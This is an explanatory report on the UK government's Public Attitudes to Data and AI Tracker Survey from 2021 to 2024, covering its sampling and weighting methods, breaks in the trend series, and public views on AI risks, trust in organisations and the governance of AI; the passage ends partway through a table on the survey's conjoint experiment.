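# The UK government's Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker Survey, 2021 to 2024: findings and use

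## How the survey was run and which waves can be compared

The UK government ran the Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker Survey in four rounds, or waves, between late 2021 and the summer of 2024. In each wave, the polling company Savanta questioned more than 4,000 adults online and about 200 more by telephone. The questions covered what people hoped for and feared from the use of personal data and artificial intelligence (AI), whom they trusted with data, and how they wanted AI governed. A tracker repeats the same questions so that a change in the answers reflects a change in opinion. This survey kept only some of its questions the same, and one of the largest apparent jumps in its results comes from a change in the question.

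### The client and the timetable

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body set up in 2018 to promote responsible use of data and AI, commissioned the tracker. When it announced the first results in March 2022, CDEI said trust was the reason for the survey, because without it organisations hesitate to invest in data-driven products and citizens stay out of data-sharing schemes. CDEI hoped to learn which safeguards people cared about and, later, whether government measures had made a difference. The survey at first covered AI less than data. The questionnaire shifted towards AI in Wave 3, after chatbots had come into wide use, so the 2021 and 2022 waves contain less about people's fears of AI.

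The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) belonged to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) during the first two waves and then moved to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). On 6 February 2024 it was renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA), which the unit said reflected its mission more accurately (Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, 2024). The minister Ian Murray (2025), in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, told Parliament that the remit had not changed with the name. Wave 4 therefore comes from the same unit as the earlier waves, under its new name.

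| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Wave 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online fieldwork | 29 Nov to 20 Dec 2021 | 27 June to 18 July 2022 | 11 to 23 Aug 2023 | 15 July to 16 Aug 2024 |
| Telephone fieldwork | 15 Dec 2021 to 14 Jan 2022 | 1 to 20 July 2022 | 15 Aug to 7 Sept 2023 | 15 July to 12 Aug 2024 |
| Published | 30 March 2022 | 2 Nov 2022 | 6 Dec 2023 | 16 Dec 2024 |
| Online sample | 4,250 | 4,320 | 4,225 | 4,947 |
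| Telephone sample | 200 | 200 | 209 | 200 |

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation originally planned to run the survey twice a year, according to the launch page of its *Public attitudes to data and AI*. The survey kept to that schedule only between Waves 1 and 2. More than a year passed between Waves 2 and 3, and ChatGPT was released during that time.

Results took three to four months to appear, which matters most for Wave 3 because the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, on 1 and 2 November 2023, took place between the interviews and publication. Savanta finished the online interviews ten weeks before the summit, and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation published *Public attitudes to data and AI* five weeks after it. The responses therefore predate coverage of the summit, and the published report was not available to attendees.

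### From panel member to percentage

Savanta drew its online respondents from a panel, a standing pool of people who have agreed to fill in surveys, rather than at random. The Wave 1 technical guide, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *CDEI's Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker Survey, December 2021*, lists emails, newsletters, sign-ups through other services and social media among the ways recruiters find panel members. Members confirm twice that they want to join, receive invitations by email and get a small payment for taking part. From Wave 2 on, CDEI named the supplier as Cint, a company that sells access to such panels.

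Savanta then set quotas, or target numbers, for each age group, gender, region, ethnic group and socio-economic grade. Once a category is full, the survey closes to anyone else in it. Some quotas interlocked. In Waves 3 and 4, Savanta monitored age within each ethnic group so that, for example, the Asian respondents would not all be young. After Wave 1, CDEI removed seven people whose recorded age was 100 because they had probably mistyped it, so the first report gives 4,257 respondents for that wave and later reports give 4,250.

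Quotas never fill perfectly, so the last step is weighting. Savanta used RIM weighting, or raking, which adjusts each person's weight until the sample's age profile matches official population figures, then does the same for gender, region and the other characteristics. Each adjustment can slightly disturb the earlier ones, so the process repeats until all the profiles match at once. The targets also changed a little between waves, because Savanta switched to newer population estimates for Wave 3 and again for Wave 4.

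In Wave 4, Savanta deliberately interviewed far more people in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland than their populations called for, so that each nation could have its own results. Weighting then reduced their share of the UK figures. According to the sample profile in the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), the 530 respondents in Northern Ireland count as 137 in the UK figures, the 501 in Wales as 231 and the 511 in Scotland as 409. Results for Northern Ireland are much more precise than in Wave 3, which had only 109 respondents there, but the UK figures are barely more precise than in earlier waves. Counting the regional weights alone, a standard approximation (square the sum of the weights, then divide by the sum of their squares) makes the 4,947 interviews equivalent to about 4,350 equally weighted ones, roughly the size of the earlier waves.

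An online panel cannot reach people who avoid the internet, and for a survey about data and AI this is an awkward group to miss. Savanta therefore telephoned about 200 people per wave from bought contact lists. From Wave 2 on, a person qualified by agreeing with at least three of five statements, or by not doing the activity at all:

- they tend not to use email
- they feel uncomfortable with tasks such as online banking
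- they prefer shopping in person to shopping online
- they find devices such as smartphones difficult
- they usually get help from family or friends with the internet

CDEI's launch page wrongly described this group as people without internet access. The Wave 1 report, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker Survey* (2022), found that 47% of them used the internet every day. The RTA's later term, "digitally disengaged", is more accurate.

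CDEI advises leaving the Wave 1 telephone results out of any comparison, which seems the only sensible course given how much changed in Wave 2. Savanta applied no quotas or weights to the Wave 1 telephone sample, whose respondents were all white and had an average age of 71. For Wave 2, the company changed three of the five screening statements, introduced quotas, and weighted the telephone sample to match digitally excluded people in a large survey by the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator. It also cut the scale of a telephone question on trust from five options to three.

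### What the margins of error are worth

If Savanta had drawn its samples at random, the usual 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving a particular answer and n is the number of people asked. The margin is widest when p is one half. For the 4,225 online respondents in Wave 3, that widest margin would be 1.96 × 0.5 / √4,225, or about 1.5 percentage points either way. For 200 telephone interviews, it would be about 7 points.

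Some telephone questions went to far fewer people. In Wave 4, only 77 answered the question about AI's impact on society, which gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Of those 77, 43% expected a positive impact and 34% a negative one, and the RTA described the first group as slightly larger. But the margin of error on the gap between the two answers is nearly 20 points, so the nine-point lead is too small to show that optimists outnumber pessimists among the digitally disengaged.

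Even these margins are not strictly valid for the tracker, because the formula assumes that every adult had a known chance of selection. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT Public Engagement Survey 2025/2026* (2026) meets that assumption because officials drew addresses at random. But nobody knows the chance that a given adult will join a commercial panel and then open a particular invitation. Weighting can correct measured imbalances, such as too few men, but not a difference in outlook between joiners and non-joiners of the same age, sex and region.

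People who answer online questionnaires for small payments are probably more relaxed about handing over personal data than people who would never sign up. If so, the online figures understate worry about data, and a larger sample would not reduce this error. It is harder to guess whether the same people are also calmer about AI.

Better Statistics, a group that campaigns for more accurate statistics, raised concerns about the survey early on with the Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics watchdog. The regulator's head, Ed Humpherson, replied in autumn 2022 that he had questioned CDEI's director about the survey's representativeness and how CDEI explained its technical aspects. CDEI was open to improvements, so he kept the matter informal and waited for the next report. Tony Dent (2022) of Better Statistics reported that his group had analysed the survey's response rates, "possibly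 too late" to affect Wave 2 much, and that the research team had withheld nothing the group asked for. CDEI thanked Better Statistics and the regulator in the Wave 2 report a few days later, but the panel was still not a random sample.

The survey's estimates of change over time are more reliable than its estimates of levels in any one wave. If panel members are, for instance, five points less worried than everyone else in every wave, subtracting one wave from another removes that difference. This assumes that the panel's make-up stays much the same, which is plausible over a year or two. CDEI also kept Wave 1 respondents out of Wave 2, so that nobody's answers would be influenced by having seen the questions before.

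### The question about data risks, and other broken trends

The change between two waves can be measured only if both asked the same question. In Waves 1 and 2, Savanta showed online respondents a list and asked which one item represented "the greatest risk for data use in society". The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2022) reports that 25% chose insecure or stolen data in Wave 1 and 28% in Wave 2. In Wave 3, Savanta asked for the greatest risks and let people pick several, and 57% chose insecure data.

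The figures do not establish that worry doubled in a year, because the question format changed. In Wave 2, another 24% named the sale of data to other organisations as the greatest risk, and any of them who also worried about hacking could not say so. If all of them had ticked both boxes under the new format, insecure data would have reached 52% without anyone changing their mind. Some of the increase may still be real, since Wave 3 fieldwork coincided with heavy coverage of data breaches at the Police Service of Northern Ireland and the Electoral Commission, but it cannot be separated from the effect of the new format. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation did not claim a trend. It charted only that year's answers in the Wave 3 report and marked reworded questions with a "b" in the data tables.

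That leaves two short series that can be compared. The rise from 25% to 28% is a fair comparison, and for random samples of that size it would be just outside the margin of error for a difference (about 1.9 points). Concern about insecure data held steady at 57% between 2023 and 2024 (Wave 4).

The same question also makes the online and telephone samples hard to compare. In Wave 4, 92% of the digitally disengaged regarded insecure data as a risk, and the RTA presented them as far more worried than the online public. But the telephone percentages for the six risks it reported add up to 523%, so the average respondent agreed that more than five of them were risks. The RTA elsewhere described the online answers as people's three greatest risks. An unknown part of the gap arises because it is much easier to agree that something is a risk than to place it in a top three.

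Other series have breaks too. The wording on regulators changed in Wave 3, and the bands on the 0 to 10 scale for AI's impact changed in Wave 4. Groupings by digital skill can't be compared between Waves 1 and 2 because CDEI scored people out of 18 in Wave 1 and out of 24 in Wave 2. It placed 1,476 people in its "low familiarity" group in Wave 1 and 394 in Wave 2. The conjoint experiments, in which people choose between pairs of invented scenarios so that analysts can infer what drives the choice, had a new design each time, so they can't show a trend. Three of them dealt with data sharing, and the one in Wave 3 dealt with uses of AI.

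The tracker can measure changes in attitudes on questions whose wording Savanta kept the same. For example, agreement that data is useful for creating products and services "that benefit me" rose from 51% in Wave 1 to 53%, 57% and 58% in the next three waves, an overall increase well beyond what sampling error would produce.

The Wave 4 report contains several small errors, so anyone using it should also check its numbers against the data tables. Its overview table lists 50 extra interviews for Wales, but the sample profile lists 501 respondents. The sizes it gives for the digital engagement groups add up to 4,225, the Wave 3 total, so the RTA evidently carried them over. It dates the start of online fieldwork to 15 July in one place and 25 July in another. In the chapter on the digitally disengaged, the online figures for insecure data and for the sale of data are swapped.

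### Since Wave 4

On 22 January 2025, five weeks after Wave 4 came out, the RTA announced that its work would pass to other parts of DSIT. Under the plan in the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), staff working on AI in the public sector joined the Government Digital Service, those checking and assuring AI products joined a new AI Opportunities Unit, and the public attitudes team joined the Digital Inclusion team.

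As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a fifth wave, nor any sign that the government has formally ended the tracker. The Wave 4 publication page still describes the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Public attitudes to data and AI* as an annual survey, but two summers have passed without a new wave.

Like the RTA, DSIT is being closed. In July 2026 a new prime minister announced that other departments would take over its functions. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* says AI strategy goes to the Cabinet Office, and Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to 'rewire government'* lists digital inclusion among the responsibilities of an enlarged DCMS. If the public attitudes team has moved with digital inclusion, it is back in the department where the tracker began and no longer in the one that makes AI strategy.

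## What people expected from AI and what they feared

The share of the online sample who had heard of AI rose from 89% in Wave 2 to 95% in Wave 3 and 96% in Wave 4, in the summer of 2024, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The share who thought they could explain it at least partly rose faster, from 57% to 66% to 71%. Nobody tested those explanations, and 71% of the Wave 4 sample also said they knew little or nothing about how data is used to train AI, so respondents probably had a fairly loose idea of what counts as explaining it. In Wave 4, 40% used chatbots in their private lives at least once a month, up from 34% a year earlier.

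People knew about AI, but few considered it a national priority. In Wave 2, Savanta showed people a list of issues facing the country and asked which mattered most. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit reported that only 2% picked the use of data and AI, compared with 57% for the economy and 28% for health. The survey took place a few months before ChatGPT was released, and the text of the later reports gives no updated figure, so the 2% is a poor guide to opinion after 2022.

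### One word for AI

In Waves 2 to 4, Savanta asked online respondents who had heard of AI to type one word for how they felt about it. "Scary" was the most common answer each time. The number of usable answers varied by wave, so the table also gives each word's share of them.

| | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Wave 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable answers | 3,132 | 3,453 | 3,225 |
| "Scary" | 292 (9.3%) | 423 (12.3%) | 444 (13.8%) |
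| "Worry" or "worried" | 171 (5.5%) | 240 (7.0%) | 289 (9.0%) |
| "Robot" | 228 (7.3%) | 151 (4.4%) | 103 (3.2%) |
| "Good" | not given | 53 (1.5%) | 116 (3.6%) |

The rise in mentions of "scary" between Waves 2 and 3 is too large to be explained by sampling error. The smaller rise after that could be sampling error, although mentions of "worried" also kept rising. The counts also depend slightly on how the analysts merged variants of a word.

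Many of the people who described AI as "scary" were not pessimistic about its effect on society. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit found that, of the 423 people who used the word in Wave 3, 140 expected AI to have a negative effect and 53 expected a positive one. The other 230 or so, more than half, gave a middling score or none. The question also can't separate everyday worries from catastrophic ones, since people could answer "scary" whether they feared for a call-centre job or for the human species.

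### Effects on different areas of life

Savanta also asked the whole online sample whether AI would have a positive or negative impact on particular areas of life. A dash in the table means that the text of that wave's report gives no figure.

| | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Wave 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of day-to-day tasks: positive | 59% | 52% | – |
| Healthcare: positive | 57% | 51% | 52% |
| Education: positive | – | 39% | 41% |
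| Job opportunities: positive | 33% | 22% | – |
| Job opportunities: negative | 34% | 43% | 40% |
| Fair treatment in society: positive | 29% | 22% | – |
| Fair treatment in society: negative | 28% | 31% | – |

Between Waves 2 and 3, optimism fell by 6 to 11 points in all four areas that have figures for both years. Views on jobs changed most. In 2022 people split evenly on whether AI would help or hurt the job opportunities of people like them, but a year later pessimists outnumbered optimists by almost two to one. On fairness, optimism fell by 7 points but pessimism rose by only 3, so part of the shift was towards having no strong view. Even after the fall, about half the sample expected AI to make daily tasks easier and to improve healthcare for their families.

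Wave 4 introduced new items. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA) reported that 54% expected AI to help monitor climate change and 40% expected it to improve public services. But 44% thought it would make online news and information less trustworthy, and 40% expected it to harm job opportunities. The share expecting a positive effect on crime prevention went from 44% to 49%, but the RTA advises against comparing the two figures because the item had changed.

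### The apparent leap from 14% to 43%

In the broadest AI question, people rated AI's overall effect on society from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The official reports group the scores into three bands, but the Wave 4 report defines the bands differently.

| | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Wave 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 16% (scores 8–10) | 14% (8–10) | 43% (6–10) |
| Neutral | 58% (4–7) | 58% (4–7) | 20% (5) |
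| Negative | 21% (0–3) | 25% (0–3) | 33% (0–4) |

Waves 2 and 3 can be compared, and they show attitudes becoming modestly more negative. (The Wave 3 report gives the Wave 2 negative figure as 20%, which makes the rise five points.) The comparison with Wave 4 is unsound because everyone who scored 6 or 7 was moved from neutral to positive, a change the Wave 4 report mentions only in a footnote saying that the bands were "slightly adjusted". The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's infographics for Wave 3 and Wave 4 (*Public Attitudes to Data and AI, Wave 4*) print the bands beside the results, but a reader who looks only at the percentages will still conclude that optimism tripled in a year.

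The new bands could account for all of the difference between Waves 3 and 4. Suppose the 58% in Wave 3's neutral band consisted of 29% who scored 6 or 7, 21% who scored 5 and 8% who scored 4, which would be an ordinary spread of scores. On the Wave 4 bands, Wave 3 would then have been 43% positive, 21% neutral and 33% negative, within a point of the actual Wave 4 results. But the published figures show only that between 14% and 72% of Wave 3 respondents scored 6 or more, so they don't rule out a real change in either direction.

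The telephone interviews show how much the bands matter. On the old bands, 3% of the digitally disengaged people asked in Wave 2 were negative and 68% neutral, which leaves at most 29% positive. The Wave 4 report gives the positive share for the same group and wave as 64%. Both figures can be right only if the analysts recalculated the second one on the new bands. The written report contains no such recalculation for the online sample. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit put the raw Wave 3 responses online in February 2024, so anyone can count how many people scored 6 or more and compare the result with the 43%.

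The best evidence on the real change comes from questions that stayed the same. Expectations rose by only one point for healthcare and two points for education, though both should have risen sharply if optimism about AI had tripled. Expected harm to jobs fell by three points, and the word "scary" was at least as common as before. Opinion on AI's overall effect probably moved by a few points at most, perhaps slightly towards optimism.

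The old bands were uneven around the scale's midpoint of 5. A score of 3 counted as negative, but a score of 7 counted as neutral. So the Wave 3 finding that pessimists outnumbered optimists by 25% to 14% partly reflects where the analysts drew the lines. The Wave 4 bands are symmetrical, and on those the optimists led by ten points.

Wave 4 also asked about AI's effect "on you personally", which 39% of the online sample expected to be positive and 29% negative. The RTA took this to mean that people were less certain of benefits for themselves than for society. That reading is fair but incomplete, because positive answers exceeded negative ones by the same ten points on both questions. More people were neutral or didn't know when asked about themselves.

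### The greatest risks, and what counts as existential

The question that bears most directly on everyday and catastrophic fears appeared in Wave 3. Savanta told online respondents that some people had suggested AI might pose risks to society, showed them a list, and asked which were the greatest. They could choose up to three. The text of the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's Wave 3 report gives overall figures for six of the answers:

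| Risk | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| AI takes people's jobs | 45% |
| Loss of human creativity and problem-solving skills | 35% |
| Humans lose control of AI | 34% |
| Use of AI for cybercrime and terrorism | 23% |
| Decisions that humans can't understand or explain | 23% |
| Biased AI leading to unfair outcomes | 14% |

For a seventh answer, harm to mental health and wellbeing, the report's text gives figures only for the youngest age group (16%) and the oldest (10%). If the figure for people aged 35 to 54 was between these, the overall figure was about 12% to 14%. The remaining options appear only in the report's chart.

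Job loss was clearly the most common fear. Loss of skills and loss of control were effectively tied, since the one-point gap between them is too small to be meaningful in a sample of this size. The report groups losing control and cybercrime as "existential risks" and calls them prevalent, and it says that smaller proportions worried about "near-term risks" such as unexplainable decisions and bias. But cybercrime and unexplainable decisions each worried 23% of respondents, so the contrast depends on the high figure for loss of control and the low figure for bias.

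The label "existential risk" is also wrong for cybercrime at least, because the term usually means a threat of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. Cybercrime is a present-day harm, and most of it is theft and fraud. Terrorists could conceivably use AI to do something far worse, for instance with a biological weapon, but the survey combined terrorism and cybercrime in one answer, so nobody can tell which one respondents had in mind.

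The option "Humans will lose control of AI" is more closely related to worry about extinction, since researchers who worry about human extinction from AI usually have in mind systems that people can no longer correct or switch off. But the option didn't specify how serious the loss of control would be or how long it would last. A respondent could have been picturing the end of humanity or a trading program that malfunctions for an afternoon. None of the six answers mentions extinction, so the 34% is better seen as an upper limit on how many people put a loss of control leading to extinction among their top three risks.

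Which kind of fear seems most common depends on how the answers are sorted. Adding up the percentages could count some people more than once, because each person could choose several risks. The share who chose cybercrime, loss of control or both lies between 34%, if everyone who chose cybercrime also chose loss of control, and 57%, if nobody chose both. At least 45% chose one or more everyday risks, because 45% chose job loss. The table below applies the same reasoning to three ways of sorting the six answers.

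| Answers treated as catastrophic | Chose at least one of them | Chose at least one of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control and cybercrime (the report's label) | 34% to 57% | 45% or more |
| Loss of control only | 34% | 45% or more |
| Loss of control and loss of human skills | 35% to 69% | 45% or more |

There is some basis for the last row. The report treats the loss of creativity and problem-solving as a labour-market worry, but some people who think about the long-term future fear that humans will slowly become too dependent on machines to run their own affairs. The published percentages cannot show whether everyday or long-term worries lead under that reading or under the report's own label. Everyday worries certainly lead only when loss of control is the only answer counted as long-term, which is also the most defensible way to sort the list. Even then, the lead is partly due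 to the choice of answers, because five of the six are everyday worries and people have more chances to pick one.

The word "greatest" is also ambiguous, because it can mean most likely or most severe. Someone who thinks job losses are almost certain and human extinction is a remote possibility might choose only jobs, and their answer would not show that they believe extinction would be far worse.

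The report suggests that worries about existential risk were common because the idea had been so visible in the months before fieldwork. This is plausible for the summer of 2023, but Wave 2 has no comparable list, so the survey can't show that the worry had grown.

Savanta asked the question again in Wave 4 and added two answers: that AI will collect and use personal data without consent, and that its energy demands will harm the environment. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit mentions the additions in its notes on method, but the results appear only in its data tables, not in its written report. Respondents could still choose no more than three answers, so a popular new answer would take choices away from the old ones. The answer on personal data could well have been popular, since more than half the sample named the theft and the sale of data among the greatest risks of data use.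 A fall in the figure for loss of control would therefore not by itself show that people had stopped worrying about it.

The Wave 4 report describes how posts on the social network X discussed AI's risks. Posts from 59 news accounts often presented the dangers in sensational terms, including loss of control and a threat to humanity. Posts from the wider public covered surveillance, misinformation, fake media and cyberattacks. These posts are weak evidence that the press focuses on catastrophe and the public on everyday harm. The search terms for the public's posts came from the survey's own questions about risks and benefits, so they would have missed conversations about anything else, and the report doesn't give the number of posts on each theme.

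### Age, sex and education

Women, people without degrees and people who could not explain AI were less optimistic about its impact on society in both Wave 3 and Wave 4, according to regressions that held other measured characteristics constant. In Wave 4, the odds of expecting a positive impact (the share of a group who expect one divided by the share who don't) were 0.60 times as high for women as for men. If half of a group of men expected AI to be good for society, the model would predict about 38% among otherwise similar women. The odds for people without degrees were 0.72 times those for graduates.

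In Wave 4 each extra decade of age multiplied the odds of optimism by 0.90, so a 65-year-old's odds were about two-thirds of a 25-year-old's. Age does not appear in the Wave 3 model, from which the analysts dropped any characteristic that made no significant difference. This contrast may reflect a difference between the models rather than a generation gap that opened in 2024. The Wave 3 model predicted scores of 8 or more and the Wave 4 model scores of 6 or more, and older people may be less inclined to give a mildly favourable score. Older people were more optimistic than average about healthcare, where 56% of over-55s expected AI to help in Wave 4, compared with 52% of the whole sample.

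The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit found in Wave 2 that people who could at least partly explain AI were more likely than others to expect it to benefit daily tasks and healthcare. They were less likely to expect benefits for jobs and fairness.

On the Wave 3 list of risks, 48% of non-graduates chose job loss, compared with 41% of graduates. People under 35 were somewhat more likely than those over 55 to choose bias (16% against 13%) and harm to mental health. The text gives no breakdown for loss of control, so readers cannot tell whether the people who feared catastrophe differed from those who feared job loss.

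### The digitally disengaged

The largest change in the survey was in the telephone sample. Among digitally disengaged people who had heard of AI, the share who expected it to harm society rose from 3% in Wave 2 to 38% in Wave 3, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

The 35-point difference is too large to be explained by the small samples. About 64% of the 200 people in Wave 2 and about 76% of the 209 in Wave 3 had heard of AI, or roughly 130 and 160 people. With random samples of those sizes, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 8 points. People who had only recently heard of AI can't account for the difference either. Even if everyone in the extra 12% had been negative and nobody else had changed their mind, the negative share would have reached only about 18%.

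Whatever the sample size, Savanta may also not have reached the same kind of people both times, and the Wave 2 figure looks strangely low. In the same summer, 21% of the online sample gave a negative score, as did 28% of online respondents with low digital familiarity. It is hard to see why people with even less digital experience would have been almost free of pessimism. The jump probably comes partly from a real response to a year of news about AI and partly from an unusually low starting point.

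Pessimism in this group did not keep rising. In Wave 4, 34% gave a negative score, defined more widely as 0 to 4, so at most 34% scored 0 to 3. The share scoring 6 or more fell from 64% in Wave 2 to 43% in Wave 4, two years later, which suggests that optimism declined. This is the only comparison on a single scale that the Wave 4 report makes for the question. The Wave 4 base of 77 may be a misprint, because 85% of the 200 people interviewed, or about 170, had heard of AI. But even with a base of 77, chance would not normally produce a fall of 21 points.

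They were more pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives than on society. About half (51%) expected AI to affect them badly, 17% expected it to do them good, and one in five gave it a score of 0.

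## Trust in regulators and views on how AI should be governed

The tracker covers trust much more than the governance of AI. Savanta asked people which organisations they trusted, whether organisations that misuse data face consequences, and in which areas governments should manage AI carefully. None of these questions was about how well a regulator could control AI.

### Trust in general and trust with data

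The general question was whether people trusted an organisation "to act in your best interest". A separate question on data covered whether they trusted the organisation to keep data safe, use it to improve services, use it to benefit society, let people make decisions about it, and be open about it. About half the online sample answered the data question for any one organisation. The table shows the share who trusted each organisation, with a dash where the report's text gives no figure.

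| | To act in your best interest, Wave 4 | To use data to benefit society, Wave 3 | To use data to benefit society, Wave 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS | 85% | 75% | 72% |
| Academic researchers | 76% | 63% | – |
| Pharmaceutical researchers | 68% | 62% | – |
| Regulators | 67% | 56% | – |
| The government | 38% | 41% | 46% |
| Social media companies | 33% | 28% | 30% |

The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit concluded that trust in organisations with data largely mirrors trust in them generally. The ranking of organisations is similar on both measures, but the levels differ. In Wave 4, trust in the NHS was 13 points lower on data than in general, while trust in the government was 8 points higher. People probably answer the general question about the government with politicians in mind, while the data question may make them think of the civil servants who keep tax and pension records.

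General trust in the government fell from 40% in Wave 1 to 33% in Wave 2 and 31% in Wave 3, then rose to 38% in Wave 4. The Wave 4 interviews began 11 days after the July 2024 general election, which put a different party in power, so the rise may partly reflect goodwill towards new ministers. The rise did not extend to the digitally disengaged, of whom 22% trusted the government.

Trust in regulators to use data to benefit society rose from 51% in Wave 2 to 56% in Wave 3. About 2,100 people answered each time, so chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 3 points. But Savanta had added examples of specific regulators to the Wave 3 question, and the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit warned that this may have contributed to the increase. The other results make this more likely, because only regulators had gained examples and only they saw a clear rise in trust. Trust in university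 researchers fell by 3 points, and trust in the other organisations barely changed. People may have found it easier to trust a body they had heard of than "regulators" in general.

Neither figure for regulators measures confidence in AI regulation. The data question covers regulators as users of data, just as it covers hospitals and social media companies. The 67% who trusted regulators in general could have been thinking of the bodies that oversee energy bills or broadcasting, and Britain had no regulator devoted to AI in 2024.

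### Whether organisations answer for misusing data

Another question, on accountability, relates more closely to enforcement. The share of the online sample who agreed that organisations are held accountable when they misuse data rose from 41% in Wave 2 (2022) to 45% in Wave 3 (2023), then fell to 40% in Wave 4 (2024). Both changes are about twice as large as chance would normally produce, but opinion in 2024 was close to its 2022 level. The unit interpreted the Wave 3 rise as a sign of growing confidence in accountability mechanisms. A year later it reported that concerns about accountability persisted.

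The fall is a little surprising because a prominent case of enforcement came shortly before Wave 4. In May 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, said it would fine the Police Service of Northern Ireland £750,000 for its data breach. But the news may have drawn more attention to the breach than to the fine.

Younger people, people in lower socio-economic grades and people from several ethnic minorities were more likely to agree. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit wrongly described Black respondents as 2.46 times as likely as White respondents to agree. The 2.46 in its regression is an odds ratio. If 38% of White respondents agreed, the model would predict that about 60% of otherwise similar Black respondents did too, not the 93% implied by "2.46 times as likely".

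Among the digitally disengaged, agreement rose from 38% in Wave 2 to 54% in Wave 3, a larger change than sampling error in a sample of 200 would explain. In Wave 3 they had more faith in accountability than the online sample did, even though they trusted most organisations less. The statement was always about data, so a person could agree with it and still doubt that anyone would hold an AI company to account for a dangerous system.

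### Where governments should manage AI carefully

In Waves 2 to 4, Savanta asked the online sample to choose from a list up to three areas in which it was important for governments to manage AI carefully, so that its use "does not lead to negative outcomes for users". In Wave 4, 29% chose healthcare, 26% the military, and 25% banking and finance.

The reports for the three waves name 11 options between them:

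- healthcare
- the military
- banking and finance
- the police
- social care
- the courts
- self-driving cars
- education
- hiring and recruitment
- welfare benefits
- the tax system (added in Wave 4)

None of these options concerns the most advanced AI. They are all settings where someone might use AI, so a person worried about how developers train and test the most powerful systems had no obvious answer to choose. The military comes nearest, since it could cover autonomous weapons. The word "users" narrows the question further, because a catastrophe would also harm people who had never used the system. The results therefore show which of these settings people wanted governments to watch, but not whether they would have ranked frontier AI above or below healthcare.

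People who chose an area did not necessarily fear AI there. In Wave 3, healthcare was also the area people picked most often (34%) when Savanta asked where AI would have the biggest positive impact over the next ten years. People may have wanted AI in healthcare to be carefully managed because they expected it to matter a great deal there.

The Wave 3 report gives inconsistent figures for healthcare. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit put the share at 29%, "down 4 percentage points from 31%". Rounding can't explain the discrepancy, because two figures that round to 31 and 29 differ by less than 3. The unit's Wave 2 report also gives 31%, and the Wave 4 report describes its own 29% as similar to the Wave 3 result, so the two levels are probably right and the four-point fall is probably wrong. The exact change should be in the wave-on-wave data tables that the unit published with Wave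 4. A fall of two points is only just outside the margin of error.

In the Wave 4 report, the unit noted that fewer people had chosen healthcare, the police and social care than in Wave 2, and suggested that public confidence in how these services govern AI might be gradually increasing. This inference is weak because each person had only three choices. Someone who chose the police in 2022 and self-driving cars in 2024 may have become more worried about cars while still wanting just as much control over police use of AI. The shares for self-driving cars, banking and welfare benefits did rise, so switches like this could explain at least some of the falls.

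The new option on the tax system is a less convincing explanation because it first appeared in Wave 4, after the largest known fall. The police were joint first in Wave 2 with 31% but outside the top three by Wave 3, so their share had dropped to 25% or less. Healthcare had also reached 29% by Wave 3 and then stayed there. The tax option may still have taken a few choices from other areas in Wave 4.

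Other answers in the survey give the confidence theory little support. Trust in the NHS to use data to improve its services fell from 78% to 73% between Waves 3 and 4. Respondents were no more likely in Wave 4 than in Wave 2 to agree that organisations are held accountable for misusing data. The theory can't be checked for the police, because Savanta dropped them from the trust questions after Wave 1. To find out whether demand for regulation had really fallen, Savanta would have had to ask about each area separately, so that respondents could choose strict rules for all 11.

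### The experiment on uses of AI

The Wave 3 conjoint experiment is the tracker's most detailed evidence on safeguards. Savanta showed each online respondent five pairs of invented scenarios and asked which in each pair they preferred. Every scenario combined one of six applications of AI, one of four benefits and one of six risks. For example, AI might identify people who need help with energy bills more accurately than other approaches, but with a risk that nobody would know it was in use. In the tracker's data-sharing experiments, people cared most about anonymity in Wave 2 and about which organisations were involved in Wave 4.

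Half the sample (2,119 people) saw the risks on their own, and the other half (2,106) saw each risk together with a safeguard against it. The analysts used their choices to estimate how often people would pick a scenario with a given feature. A score of 50 means the feature made no difference, 100 means people would always pick the scenario, and 0 means they never would.

When the risks appeared without safeguards, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit attributed 61% of people's decisions to the AI application, 24% to the risk and 15% to the benefit. With safeguards, the shares were 64%, 24% and 13%. Without safeguards, detecting cancer from an x-ray scored 76.7 and finding people who need help with energy bills scored 61.4, while assessing whether someone will fail to repay a loan scored 32.8 and marking homework scored about 33.

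The percentages, including the 61% for application, reflect how much the options under each heading differ in appeal, so they don't show that people care more about what AI does than about whether it is safe. The best and worst applications were 44 points apart, compared with 22 points for the risks and 7 for the benefits. If all six applications had been medical, the application would have counted for less and the risks for more. The risks listed were also mild. They covered data theft, bias and various kinds of opacity, but no deaths or loss of control over AI, so the experiment can't show how heavily people would weigh a catastrophic risk.

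The table shows the score for each risk with and without its safeguard.

| Risk | Safeguard | Risk alone | With safeguard | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information could be stolen | Information is safe and secure | 38.2 | 46.2 | +8.0 |
| AI is biased against certain groups | Bias is identified and reduced | 43.3 | 44.7 | +1.4 |
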